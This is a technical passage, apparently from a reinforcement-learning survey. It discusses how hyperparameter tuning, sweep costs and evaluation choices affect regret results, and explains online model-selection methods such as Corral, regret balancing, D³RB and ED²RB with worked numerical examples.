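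In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) show that what a learner observes affects how well its regret can be predicted. They trained DQN on two kinds of grid world and on versions of the games Freeway and Breakout. In each problem, DQN received either an image or a list of numbers describing the state. They then used a linear model to predict its regret from the effective horizon, the gaps, the diameter, and the types of game and observation. This model explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Separate models for each type of observation explained 60% for lists of numbers and 30% for images.

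The effective horizon, gaps and diameter don't change with the form of the observations, so they can't explain why regret differs between the two forms. The 9% may also partly reflect the choice of model. Images raised regret in the simple grid worlds and lowered it in Freeway and Breakout, but the model used the same fixed adjustment for images in every problem. The high correlation in BRIDGE may not carry over when the observations change. This doesn't contradict BRIDGE, which measured the number of steps to an optimal policy instead of regret and did not mix two forms of observation for the same problem.

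For problems too large to list in a table, researchers have tried to estimate difficulty from random policies. One such measure, policy information capacity, is how strongly a neural network's randomly chosen weights determine the total reward. A strong dependence is supposed to indicate an easy task. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested it on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. With 10,000 random networks per task, it rated an arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one. A related measure rated tasks that reward only reaching the target as easier than tasks that also reward getting closer. Both rankings contradict what robotics and earlier reinforcement learning experiments indicate.

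It can also be unclear which problem a bound would apply to. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, shows how much the usual Atari experiments differ from the MDP one might assume. Researchers usually clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so the learner can't distinguish a reward of 1 from one of 1,000. A bound on regret in the clipped rewards therefore doesn't bound the loss in game score. Some software libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and others wait until the game is over, and this choice greatly changed DQN's results in Castro's tests. Most learners also maximise discounted reward, while researchers report the undiscounted score, so a policy optimal for the learner's objective may not get the highest score.

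## Choosing settings before learning starts

Theorems rarely supply settings that work well in practice. The theorem for Q-learning allowed a step size of around one millionth, and confidence widths taken from proofs are often wider than necessary. Practitioners therefore choose many settings, usually called hyperparameters, by trial runs. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 16 of them for DQN, 24 for PPO and 34 for Agent57, a later Atari-playing learner, excluding the settings of the neural network. Five candidate values for each of PPO's 24 hyperparameters would give about 6 × 10¹⁶ combinations.

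### How a sweep works

In a sweep, the practitioner lists the settings to vary and a few values for each, runs the learner several times with every combination, and keeps the combination with the best average result. Runs of the same combination use different seeds. A seed is the number that initialises the random number generator and so determines the network's initial weights and the noise. The practitioner then runs the chosen combination again with fresh seeds and reports only the new runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a reasonable place to start and much better than tuning by hand. The experiments in *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) use this procedure, with seeds 0 to 9 for choosing settings and seeds 10 to 19 for the reported results.

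Fresh seeds are necessary because the best average in a sweep is partly luck. Suppose 100 settings all have the same true performance, and single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. An average of three runs then has a standard deviation of 5.8, and the highest of 100 such averages will typically be about 14 points above the true performance. This excess, called maximisation bias, is still 4.6 points with 30 runs per setting. Rerunning the winner gives an unbiased estimate of its performance but doesn't reveal whether another setting was better. As Patterson and colleagues point out, 100 fresh runs can produce a very tight confidence interval around the performance of the wrong setting.

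They suggest resampling each setting's runs many times and picking the best average each time. The spread of these results shows how uncertain the choice is. The method can't overcome maximisation bias, although they also present it as a way to do so. Every repetition takes a maximum again, so the resampled result is, in expectation, at least as high as the best average in the original sweep.

A sweep with few runs also tends to favour too little exploration. In the two-armed example with a true noise level of 2 and a million rounds, a learner that assumes σ = 1 does worse on average than one that assumes σ = 2, because a very low first reward from arm A can ruin almost the whole run. But this happens in only about one run in 500, so about 94% of sweeps with 30 runs per setting won't include it, and in most of those sweeps σ = 1 will look better.

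### What a sweep costs

A regret bound covers one full run of a fixed configuration. It excludes the learner's losses while that configuration was being tuned. It also doesn't account for the effect of selection, because expected regret is an average over all runs of one configuration, while a tuned result is the best of many such averages.

*When and How to Trust the Expert* (2026) tunes each method on each task with 30 trials, and each trial trains 20 learners for up to a million steps, so the sweep takes up to 600 million interactions. The search stops weak trials early, but never before 300,000 steps, so the total is at least 180 million. Someone who then ran a single learner for a million steps would have used at least 180 times as many interactions for tuning as for the run itself.

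In a simulator these interactions take only computing time, but in the field they sacrifice real rewards. Suppose someone tunes σ for UCB on the two-armed problem itself, trying five values with 20 runs per value and 1,000 rounds per run. If each run loses 30, like a typical run with σ = 1, the sweep loses 3,000, whereas the theorem bounds the final run's loss at 222. The bound for a single UCB run over all 101,000 rounds would be about 370. The sweep would also leave no doubt that A is the better arm, so the tuned learner would have nothing left to learn. Tuning is worthwhile only if the setting will be used on other problems, or if mistakes during tuning do little harm.

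Patterson and colleagues give data-centre cooling as a case where testing even a handful of settings on the real system may be unrealistic. Supervised learning has a general method for comparing settings, cross-validation, which tests them on held-back data. Reinforcement learning has no general equivalent because its data depend on the learner's actions, so a log from one learner doesn't contain what a learner with different settings would have encountered.

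### Gains that depend on tuning

If the best setting were the same everywhere, one expensive sweep would be enough for good. Adkins and colleagues measure how far this is from true. They first put results from different environments on a common scale. With p₅ and p₉₅ as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results in an environment, a setting's score there is

(average result − p₅)/(p₉₅ − p₅).

The algorithm's sensitivity is then

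(average of the best scores in each environment) − (best average score of any single setting).

Suppose one setting scores 0.9 and 0.2 in two environments, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. Tuning for each environment separately gives an average of 0.8. The second is the best single setting, with an average of 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 0.15.

They applied the measure to seven versions of PPO on five simulated robots. For each version, they tried five values of four settings: two step sizes, the strength of a term that encourages random actions, and a parameter that controls how PPO estimates future reward. This made 625 combinations, and they ran each one 200 times on each robot for three million steps per run. Each version took 1.9 trillion steps, for a total of 13 trillion.

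Six of the versions added some form of normalisation, which rescales quantities inside the learner. Three of these rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average action. All three raised both the fully tuned score and the sensitivity, although one would expect rescaling to make a single setting work more widely, since rewards differ greatly in size between environments. In the two that divide the advantage by the spread between high and low returns, sensitivity rose by more than the score did. By the definition of sensitivity, the best single setting for all five robots must therefore have scored lower, so these two versions benefit only users who tune for each robot separately.

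None of the six both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. The five robot tasks are fairly similar, so the result may not hold for other environments, although leaving out any one robot hardly changed it. Adkins and colleagues discarded combinations that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged only the runs that did not diverge, which makes fragile settings look somewhat better than they are.

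Two algorithms can be equally sensitive to their settings even though one needs a single setting tuned carefully and the other needs many. Adkins and colleagues so also count the smallest number of settings a user must tune per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some versions of PPO, the score levelled off once three of the four settings were tuned, while for others it kept rising almost linearly. The ranking of the versions also changed with the number of settings tuned, so a practitioner with time to tune only one or two may be better off with a version other than the one that scores highest when all four are tuned.

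### One setting for every environment

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turn the single-setting requirement into a way of comparing algorithms. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every setting in every environment a few times, for instance three.
2. Convert each result to the share of all runs in that environment, by any algorithm with any setting, that did worse.
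3. Choose the setting with the highest average over all environments.
4. Run that one setting many more times in every environment.

They first checked how reliable ordinary tuning is when each environment gets its own best setting. They ran four algorithms 250 times with every setting on six small tasks, and treated the ranking from all these runs as the truth. They then drew small samples from the runs to simulate 10,000 papers, and counted how many ranked the algorithms wrongly:

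| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

The benchmark ranked the algorithms correctly overall in all 10,000 simulated papers, using three runs per setting to choose the settings and 250 for the final evaluation. This took 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 hours for conventional tuning with ten runs. The benchmark needs fewer tuning runs because it pools the six tasks. For the same reason, it is no more reliable for identifying the best algorithm on Acrobot alone.

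The scores fell when all six tasks shared one setting, in some cases by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A variant of DQN looked reliable when tuned separately for each task, but with the shared setting that worked best across all six, it did worse than random actions in Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

Tuning on a few related problems worked badly in these tests as a substitute for tuning on the real one. Patterson and colleagues chose settings on two randomly selected tasks, with 100 runs per setting, and evaluated them on all six. The ranking of the algorithms varied greatly with the choice of the two tasks, and settings chosen on other tasks often failed on Lunar Lander. However, two tasks are a very small sample, and results from a much larger collection are more encouraging.

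### A million GPU-hours of tuning on fixed datasets

That collection comes from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026). The study covers only offline policy learning, in which an algorithm trains on a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try actions itself. Some of the algorithms use the recorded rewards, and others only imitate the recorded actions. Since none of them explore, there is no regret during learning, and the results may not carry over to learners that collect their own data.

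The study trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets from simulated robots, mazes and Atari games. It ran about 200 trials with different settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and a score of 1 to the policy that produced the data.

Omi and colleagues found that results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running more seeds therefore can't make up for trying only a few settings, but once a search has found good settings, further tuning may mostly select those that had lucky seeds.

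On robot and maze tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a budget large enough to find a good policy may be too small to show which algorithm is better. On Atari, the ranking became fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. Part of that rise may be maximisation bias, because the best score rises with the number of trials even if all settings are equally good. Tuning also changed published conclusions. On 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL performed worse than BCQ with the settings recommended in the original papers, but better after tuning.

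Omi and colleagues found that one to three settings accounted for most of the differences in score, but which ones depended on the algorithm and the dataset. On Atari, the learning rate (step size) mattered most for every algorithm. On the other tasks, the most important setting was the discount factor for BCQ, the number of units per layer for another algorithm and the strength of a penalty for a third. They measured importance by rank correlation, which detects settings that consistently raise or lower the score as they increase. The correlation could be near zero for a crucial setting that works best at a middle value and equally badly on either side.

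Their most useful result for a practitioner is that good settings partly transfer to new environments. They took the best 10% of trials from other environments and used the median value of each setting as a new default. In 25 environments left out of that calculation, the average of the middle half of the scores was 0.70 with these defaults, compared with 0.47 with a standard software library's defaults and 0.93 with full tuning. The new defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new problem. The failure on two of six small tasks doesn't contradict this, since a median over many environments depends much less on any one of them.

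### Choices that change the problem

A sweep compares settings on one problem, but some choices in a typical experiment define the problem itself, such as whether to clip rewards in Atari and how to treat the loss of a life. Castro argues that researchers state algorithms for an MDP but test them on software without making clear how it relates to any MDP, so it is hard to know what will carry over to another application.

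By default, the software repeats each chosen action for four frames, merges the last two into one image, and gives the network the four most recent images. A single image of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so it is not a state in the sense the theorems require. In Castro's tests with DQN, changing the number of repeated or stacked frames changed the scores substantially. These tests used only five seeds per game, which is enough to show that the choices matter but not to measure their effect exactly.

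Repeating each action for four frames cuts the number of decisions per episode, H, to a quarter, so the H³ factor in the sample complexity of an episodic MDP falls by a factor of 64. But it also changes the optimal value, v*, to that of the best policy that acts only every fourth frame. A learner can have zero regret against that policy and still score lower than a policy that acts more often.

The set of actions can change too. The Atari joystick has 18 possible inputs, but the software reduces them to 8 by default for the game Phoenix. Moving an experiment between libraries can also change the problem, because losing a life ends the episode by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 but not in Dopamine and Gymnasium.

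Time limits have the same effect. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, and early learners needed a few thousand steps for their first success. A later version moves the car back to the start after 200 steps. In tests by Patterson and colleagues, a neural-network learner did much better and varied much less between runs with this limit than with a limit of 10,000 steps. Without the shorter limit, some runs would have stayed stuck. A practitioner who includes the time limit in a sweep may choose a value that improves the score by making the task easier.

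### Tuning when a single run is expensive

In reinforcement learning for language models, a model typically writes several solutions to a problem with a checkable answer, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Full sweeps over the settings are rare because the runs take so much computing time. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), testing one design choice on a model with 8 billion parameters took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, thirty trials with three seeds each would take at least 315,000 GPU-hours. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) mostly used a library's default values and adjusted settings after looking at the model's answers, because there wasn't enough computing power for a full sweep.

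In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used six models of at most 4 billion parameters, which were small enough to allow 1,668 runs. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study, and used the same seeds for the methods they compared so that shared random variation would cancel out. One method they tested trains on problems the model is predicted to solve about half the time. It raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on one model and 0.8 on another. Standard training with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of these gains. An improvement over a baseline can therefore be real and repeatable but of little use to someone willing to change one setting of the baseline.

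In their other main result, a method that scores the intermediate steps of a solution was 1.5 points ahead of standard training after the same number of updates. To obtain these scores, it generates extra text, which makes up 91% of all the text it produces. When both methods generated the same amount of text, it completed 50 updates while standard training completed 584, and it ended 14.3 points behind. Counting only updates leaves out the extra text, just as counting regret from the start of the final run leaves out the sweep before it.

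Small test sets also make tuning harder. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) repeatedly evaluated nine models from early 2025. On small sets of competition problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The models were already trained, so this variation came only from sampling their answers. Many improvements that papers had credited to reinforcement learning were smaller than this variation. The researchers advise averaging at least ten evaluation runs. Ten runs would reduce the standard deviation to between 1.6 and 4.7 points, but a gain of one or two points would still be hard to detect on a set of 30 problems.

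Evaluating the same trained model repeatedly doesn't measure the variation between training runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation across three training seeds was at most about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for one with 7 billion. This suggests that training can be fairly repeatable, but three runs are weak evidence. If results are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.5 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.26 to 3.1.

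### Which choices a practitioner can defend

Some settings should come from knowledge of the problem. These include the range of the rewards, the length of an episode and upper limits on noise or feature length. If the user doesn't know these values exactly, they can overestimate them and accept some extra exploration. The user must also fix the choices that define the task, such as time limits, repeated actions and the final evaluation measure, before the sweep and keep them the same for every algorithm. If the sweep then favours a σ below the known noise level, the user can keep the larger value so that the theorem still applies, or take the smaller one and rely on the test runs alone.

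The obvious settings to sweep are the step size and the strength of exploration, along with one or two specific to the algorithm. Because the important settings differ between problems, it makes sense to try random combinations of all the plausible ones first and then concentrate on those that matter. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials, which is sensible where runs take little compute, although the figure comes from offline learning. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the range was too narrow. Every algorithm in a comparison, including the baseline, needs the same number of trials. Castro recalls that a new method had supposedly beaten Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, until other researchers tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger.

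The user also has to decide what counts as the "best" setting. With one set of default settings on Cartpole, where the learner balances a pole, about 70% of DQN's runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250, so few runs scored near the mean of about 89. Patterson and colleagues compared step sizes on this task and found that 2⁻⁹ had the highest mean, 2⁻¹⁰ had the best successful runs, and 2⁻⁷ had the fewest disastrous runs. Someone who will deploy a single learner may well prefer 2⁻⁷.

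The number of seeds should depend on how often the failures that matter occur. In Puddle World, one of the small tasks, about 5% of DQN's runs went badly wrong. With ten runs, there is a 60% chance of seeing no such failure, and with 30 runs the chance is still 21%. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A handful of seeds per setting is acceptable for a first selection, but the final evaluation needs at least 30 new ones, and more if rare failures would be serious.

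A useful report gives the range of values tried for each setting, the number of trials and seeds, the rule for choosing the final values, and the total number of interactions, including those used in the sweep. It shows the individual final runs as well as their mean, and names the library version and the discount factors used in training and evaluation. If there is no simulator and no data from similar problems, a practitioner can start with default settings carried over from other problems and let the learner compare a few alternatives during the run.

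## Testing and replacing settings during learning

In online model selection, a selector compares configurations during the run instead of before it. Each configuration becomes a separate base learner. The pool of learners might contain copies of UCB with different noise settings, linear bandit algorithms with different numbers of features or different guesses for ε, or neural-network learners with different step sizes.

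In each round, the selector picks one base learner, which chooses the action, receives the reward and updates itself. The other learners don't change. In an episodic MDP, a round is a whole episode and the reward is the episode's total, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The total regret is the sum of the base learners' losses in the rounds when they act. A regret bound for a selector therefore includes the losses from trying out bad configurations, whereas a bound for a configuration found by a sweep omits them.

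### Why an ordinary bandit algorithm is a doubtful selector

UCB's proof does not cover choosing among base learners, even if each learner is treated as an arm in a bandit problem. The proof assumes that an arm's average reward stays the same, but a base learner usually gets better the more often it acts.

Suppose UCB chooses between two learners for T = 10,000 rounds, with σ = ½ and δ = 1/T², and the optimal policy earns 0.9 per round. One learner has settled on a policy that earns 0.5. The other, a slow starter, averages 0.4 during its first 1,000 plays, while it explores, and earns 0.9 from then on. UCB plays the slow starter only about 530 times, so that learner never finishes exploring. UCB loses about 4,050 in total compared with the optimal policy, whereas the slow starter on its own would have lost 500.

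Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, trace this failure to the benchmark in the bandit guarantee. The guarantee compares the selector with the rewards that the base learners actually earned during the run, but the user wants a comparison with what the best learner would have earned by acting in every round. They prove that no selector can guarantee low regret against this second benchmark for arbitrary base learners. In their counterexample, one of two learners would have constant regret on its own, yet every selector's expected regret grows in proportion to T. This happens because the learners behave quite differently when they act in only some of the rounds. A guarantee for a selector therefore needs an assumption about how interruptions affect the base learners.

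### Corral

Agarwal and colleagues propose a selector called Corral, which draws a base learner at random in each round and adjusts the probabilities as rewards come in. An older bandit algorithm, EXP3, does this too, but a learner's probability shrinks exponentially as it falls behind. In Corral, the reciprocal of the probability grows only in proportion to the shortfall. For example, two learners might start out equally likely, with the selector's learning rate set to 0.01. If one learner's estimated total reward then falls 1,000 behind the other's, EXP3 picks it with a probability of about 0.005%, and Corral's basic update gives it about 9%. Corral also raises a learner's learning rate whenever its probability reaches a new low, so a learner that improves late can recover faster.

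Corral works with losses instead of rewards, and divides each base learner's loss by the probability with which it picked that learner. A learner with a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 0.5 receives a loss of 5 in about one round out of ten and 0 in the rest. This feedback equals the true loss on average but varies a great deal. Corral's guarantee therefore requires every base learner to be stable, meaning that such feedback multiplies its regret bound by at most ρ^α, where ρ is the largest reciprocal probability during the run and α is a constant of at most 1. If α = ½ and the lowest probability is 1%, the bound may become ten times larger. Many standard algorithms are stable, some only after small changes, but each one has to be checked.

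*Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) removes this requirement for problems whose contexts and rewards come from fixed distributions. Its version of Corral passes on the original rewards and puts a wrapper around each base learner. Whenever the selector picks a learner, the learner first plays its current policy and learns from the result. It then plays a policy drawn at random from those it has used so far. If the learner's regret after n plays is at most U(n), the random policy loses at most U(n)/n on average. This bound falls as n grows, even when the learner is currently trying a bad policy. The method requires each learner to have a regret bound that holds with high probability, and the program must store every past policy.

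Corral has its own learning rate, and the best value depends on the regret of the best base learner. Pacchiano and colleagues show that if that regret is c√T and the user knows c, Corral's regret is also of order c√T. If the user doesn't know c, the order rises to c²√T. For c = 10 and a million rounds, c√T is 10,000 and c²√T is 100,000. A simpler selector that guarantees every learner a minimum share of the rounds has regret of order cT^(2/3), which is lower than c²√T when c is above T^(1/6), or 10 in this example.

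### Deriving the misspecification test

Other selectors check whether a learner's rewards are consistent with its candidate regret bound. Pacchiano and colleagues derive this test in their 2020 paper on regret balancing.

Let r̄ᵢ be learner i's average reward over its nᵢ plays, and v* the value of the optimal policy. With M learners, the confidence width for learner i is

wᵢ = c√(ln(M ln nᵢ/δ)/nᵢ),

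where c is a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, every learner's average reward stays within this width of the average value of the policies it has used, at every point in the run.

No policy is worth more than v*, so each learner j supplies a lower limit on v*:

v* ≥ r̄ⱼ − wⱼ.

If learner i keeps to its candidate bound Rᵢ, its policies fall short of v* by at most Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ on average. Its record then also supplies an upper limit:

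v* ≤ r̄ᵢ + wᵢ + Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ.

The two limits contradict each other if

r̄ᵢ + wᵢ + Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ < r̄ⱼ − wⱼ.

In that case learner i's candidate bound must be false, and the test flags learner i. The test does not use the unknown v*, so the selector can run it on rewards alone.

Suppose two learners average 0.50 and 0.60, with c = 1 and δ = 0.05. Learner 1's candidate bound is d√n, so its allowed regret per round is d/√n. The coefficient d starts at 1:

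| Plays by each learner | Coefficient d | Upper limit from learner 1 | Lower limit from learner 2 | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.525 | no |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.534 | 0.576 | yes |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.544 | 0.576 | yes |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.564 | 0.576 | yes |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.604 | 0.576 | no |

At 1,000 plays each, the widths are 0.075, too large for a difference of 0.1 between the averages to rule out a coefficient of 1. At 10,000 plays each, the widths are 0.024 and the same difference rules it out. If the averages stay at these values, the test first flags learner 1 at about 3,400 plays each. Repeatedly doubling the coefficient from 1 to 8 clears the flag at 10,000 plays, but doesn't show that 8 is large enough. If learner 2 is optimal and the averages are exact, learner 1 has lost 1,000 in 10,000 plays, which is a coefficient of 10. The test still accepts 8 because it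 allows for chance error in both averages.

The choice c = 1 is reasonable here. For rewards between 0 and 1, the concentration bound in the 2023 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues gives a width of about 0.022 at 10,000 plays. The test in the 2025 paper by Afshar and Pacchiano has a misprint that puts the division by n inside the logarithm, which would make the expression under the root negative at 1,000 plays.

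### Regret balancing with elimination

The selector in the 2020 paper combines this test with a simple rule. In each round, it picks the learner whose candidate bound, evaluated at the number of plays it has had so far, is smallest:

```
start: all M learners are active; nᵢ = 0 and Uᵢ = 0 for each
in each round:
    i ← the active learner with the smallest Rᵢ(nᵢ)
    let learner i act, receive reward r and update itself
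    nᵢ ← nᵢ + 1;  Uᵢ ← Uᵢ + r
    for each active learner k:
        if Uₖ/nₖ + wₖ + Rₖ(nₖ)/nₖ < the largest Uⱼ/nⱼ − wⱼ among active j:
            remove learner k
```

The rule keeps the candidate bounds of all active learners roughly equal, so if every learner is well-specified, the total regret is at most about M times the smallest bound. The test is meant to remove learners whose bounds are false. With high probability it never removes a well-specified learner, because a true upper limit on v* cannot fall below a true lower limit.

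A misspecified learner can still cause large losses without failing the test. Suppose the good learner has the candidate bound 10√n and a bad one has the false bound √n. Balancing gives the bad learner 100 times as many rounds, so after 1,010,000 rounds it has played 1,000,000 and the good learner 10,000. The good learner may have lost 10 × √10,000 = 1,000, or 0.1 per round. If the bad learner also loses 0.1 per round, their averages are equal and the test doesn't detect the misspecification. The selector has then lost about 101,000. The good learner alone would have lost at most about 10,050, since its loss per round would have kept falling as it learned.

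Pacchiano and colleagues prove that this is about as bad as it gets. If the candidate bounds are dᵢ√n, B of the learners are misspecified and d* is the coefficient of any well-specified learner, the regret is at most of order

(M + d*√B) · d*√T,

up to logarithms. They also give a better bound for the case where every misspecified learner loses at least a fixed amount Δ per round. The test then eventually removes all the bad learners, and the extra cost almost stops growing. With d* = 10 and Δ = 0.1, however, this extra cost is of order d*⁴/Δ = 100,000, so the better bound only helps in runs of more than about a million rounds.

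Without episodes, the selector must also set how long a learner acts before another takes over, because an action's effects may appear much later. Masoumian and Wright's selector runs a learner until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Each learner first needs a warm-up as long as the shortest run its guarantee covers. With five learners and an upper limit of 10 on the span, the warm-up takes 500,000 rounds. After the warm-up, the regret added by selection again grows linearly with the number of learners.

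### D³RB and ED²RB

Balancing with elimination needs a candidate regret bound for each learner, and the bounds that theorems supply can be several times the actual regret or more. The user could include several copies of each learner with different bounds, but this enlarges the pool. The 2023 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues introduces two selectors that work out the bounds from the rewards instead.

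Both use a learner's regret coefficient, which is its realised regret after n plays divided by √n, or a fixed minimum d_min if that is larger. A learner with a regret of 500 after 10,000 plays has a regret coefficient of 5. The selector can't calculate the coefficient because regret depends on the unknown v*, so it keeps an estimate d̂ that starts at d_min. The product d̂√n, called the balancing potential φ, estimates the learner's regret so far. The learner with the lowest potential acts next.

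Doubling Data-Driven Regret Balancing (D³RB) applies the misspecification test with d̂√n as the candidate bound and doubles d̂ after each flag. Estimating Data-Driven Regret Balancing (ED²RB) calculates d̂ from the difference between the averages:

```
start: d̂ᵢ = φᵢ = d_min, nᵢ = 0 and Uᵢ = 0 for each learner
in each round:
    i ← the learner with the smallest φᵢ
    let learner i act, receive reward r and update itself
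    nᵢ ← nᵢ + 1;  Uᵢ ← Uᵢ + r
    L ← the largest Uⱼ/nⱼ − wⱼ among learners that have acted

    D³RB:   if Uᵢ/nᵢ + wᵢ + d̂ᵢ/√nᵢ < L, then d̂ᵢ ← 2d̂ᵢ
            φᵢ ← d̂ᵢ√nᵢ

    ED²RB:  d̂ᵢ ← the larger of d_min and √nᵢ · (L − Uᵢ/nᵢ − wᵢ)
            φᵢ ← d̂ᵢ√nᵢ, but at least the old φᵢ and at most twice the old φᵢ
```

Neither selector removes a learner. Suppose D³RB runs from the start with d_min = 1 and two learners whose averages stay at 0.50 and 0.60. They act equally often until the test first flags learner 1, at about 3,400 plays each. Learner 1's estimate and potential then double, and learner 2 acts alone until its potential catches up, at about 13,500 plays. Learner 1 acts once, the test flags it again, and its estimate rises to 4. It then waits until learner 2 has had about 54,000 plays. By that point, learner 1 has acted in only 6% of the rounds.

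ED²RB computes a suitable estimate directly instead of reaching it through a series of doublings. When each learner has been played 10,000 times, it sets learner 1's estimate to √10,000 × (0.5757 − 0.5243), or 5.14. If the estimate jumps, the limits on φ keep the potential from falling, or from more than doubling in one round.

The slow starter does much better under D³RB than under UCB. While it explores, its average is 0.1 below the steady learner's, and the test needs about 3,400 plays of each learner to detect a gap of that size. D³RB therefore alternates between them, and the slow starter finishes exploring within about 2,000 rounds. At about 1,900 plays each, the test flags the steady learner instead. If the slow starter needed 5,000 exploratory plays, the test would flag it before it finished, and finishing would take more than 80,000 rounds.

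Because the potentials stay roughly equal, a learner's share of the rounds is roughly proportional to 1/d̂². Afshar and Pacchiano state this as an exact theorem about the true regret coefficients, so learners with coefficients of 1, 2 and 4 would get 76%, 19% and 5% of the rounds. The theorem is better treated as describing a tendency, since D³RB balances estimated coefficients and the proof shows only that the potentials are equal to within a factor of three.

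### What the regret bound allows

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of D³RB after T rounds is at most of order

d*M√T + d*²√(MT),

up to logarithmic factors, if d_min = 1. To find d*, take the highest regret coefficient that each learner reached during the run and pick the lowest of these. The first term arises because the selector keeps all M potentials close to that of the best learner, so each learner can lose something of order d*√T. The second term is the damage that a learner can do while its average looks no worse than the best learner's. This can reach order d*²√n for a learner with n plays, and the sum over all learners is largest when they share the rounds equally, which gives d*²√(MT).

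For five learners, d* = 10 and a million rounds, the terms are 50,000 and about 224,000, while the best learner's own bound would be 10,000. With the constants from the proof, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the total is about 2.1 million, which is more than the one million that any selector could lose in that many rounds. The bound becomes informative only after about 4.5 million rounds. As with UCBVI, the bound is a better guide to how regret grows than to its size.

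The bound for ED²RB has the same form, but its d* can be smaller. Suppose a learner accumulates regret of 100 in its first 400 plays and none afterwards. Its regret coefficient is 5 after 400 plays and 1 after 10,000. D³RB's bound depends on the peak of 5, while ED²RB's depends on values near the end of the run.

In both bounds, d* refers to realised regret, so including several copies of the same unreliable learner can help. The crude learner from the two-armed example settles on the inferior arm with probability 36%, but the probability that five independent copies all do so is 0.6%. Afshar and Pacchiano show that if each copy fails independently with probability γ, then ln δ/ln γ copies, rounded up, are enough to keep the probability that they all fail to at most δ. The selector can also fail, which adds to the overall risk.

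### Lower bounds on selection

*The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (Marinov and Zimmert, 2021) shows that a selector must incur extra regret for not knowing which learner it needs, so the factor d*² is not just a weakness of D³RB. In the paper's construction, a safe action earns ½ + Δ/4 on average, and two risky actions each earn ½. Each of k policies chooses between the risky actions according to the context, and one of these policies may earn ½ + Δ/2. Playing a risky action reveals how all k policies would have done in that round, while playing the safe action reveals nothing.

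Finding out whether a good policy exists takes on the order of ln k/Δ² risky plays. If no such policy exists, each of these plays costs Δ/4. A selector that promises regret of at most C√T in that case can therefore afford only about C√T/Δ risky plays. When Δ is a small enough multiple of ln k/(C√T), this is too few. The selector then has a substantial chance of missing a good policy that does exist, which costs it Δ/4 in most rounds. Over T rounds, this adds up to a regret of order

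(ln k/C)√T.

A learner designed from the start to search the k policies would have regret of order √(ln k)·√T, which is 10√T if ln k = 100. A selector that guarantees √T in the simple case can guarantee no better than ln k·√T, or 100√T, when it has to search the k policies. A selector could instead guarantee 10√T in both cases. Marinov and Zimmert construct a selector that can achieve any of these compromises, up to factors that depend on the number of learners and actions. They prove the full trade-off for selectors that choose a policy without using the current context. For selectors that use the context, they prove a weaker result that still rules out achieving the best rate in both cases.

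In D³RB and ED²RB, the user makes this compromise by setting d_min. Ignoring M and logarithms, the coefficient of √T in Pacchiano and colleagues' bound is d*²/d_min + d_min. For d* = 10, the coefficient is 101 if d_min = 1 and 20 if d_min = 10. But with d_min = 10, it can't fall below 10 even if some learner has almost no regret.

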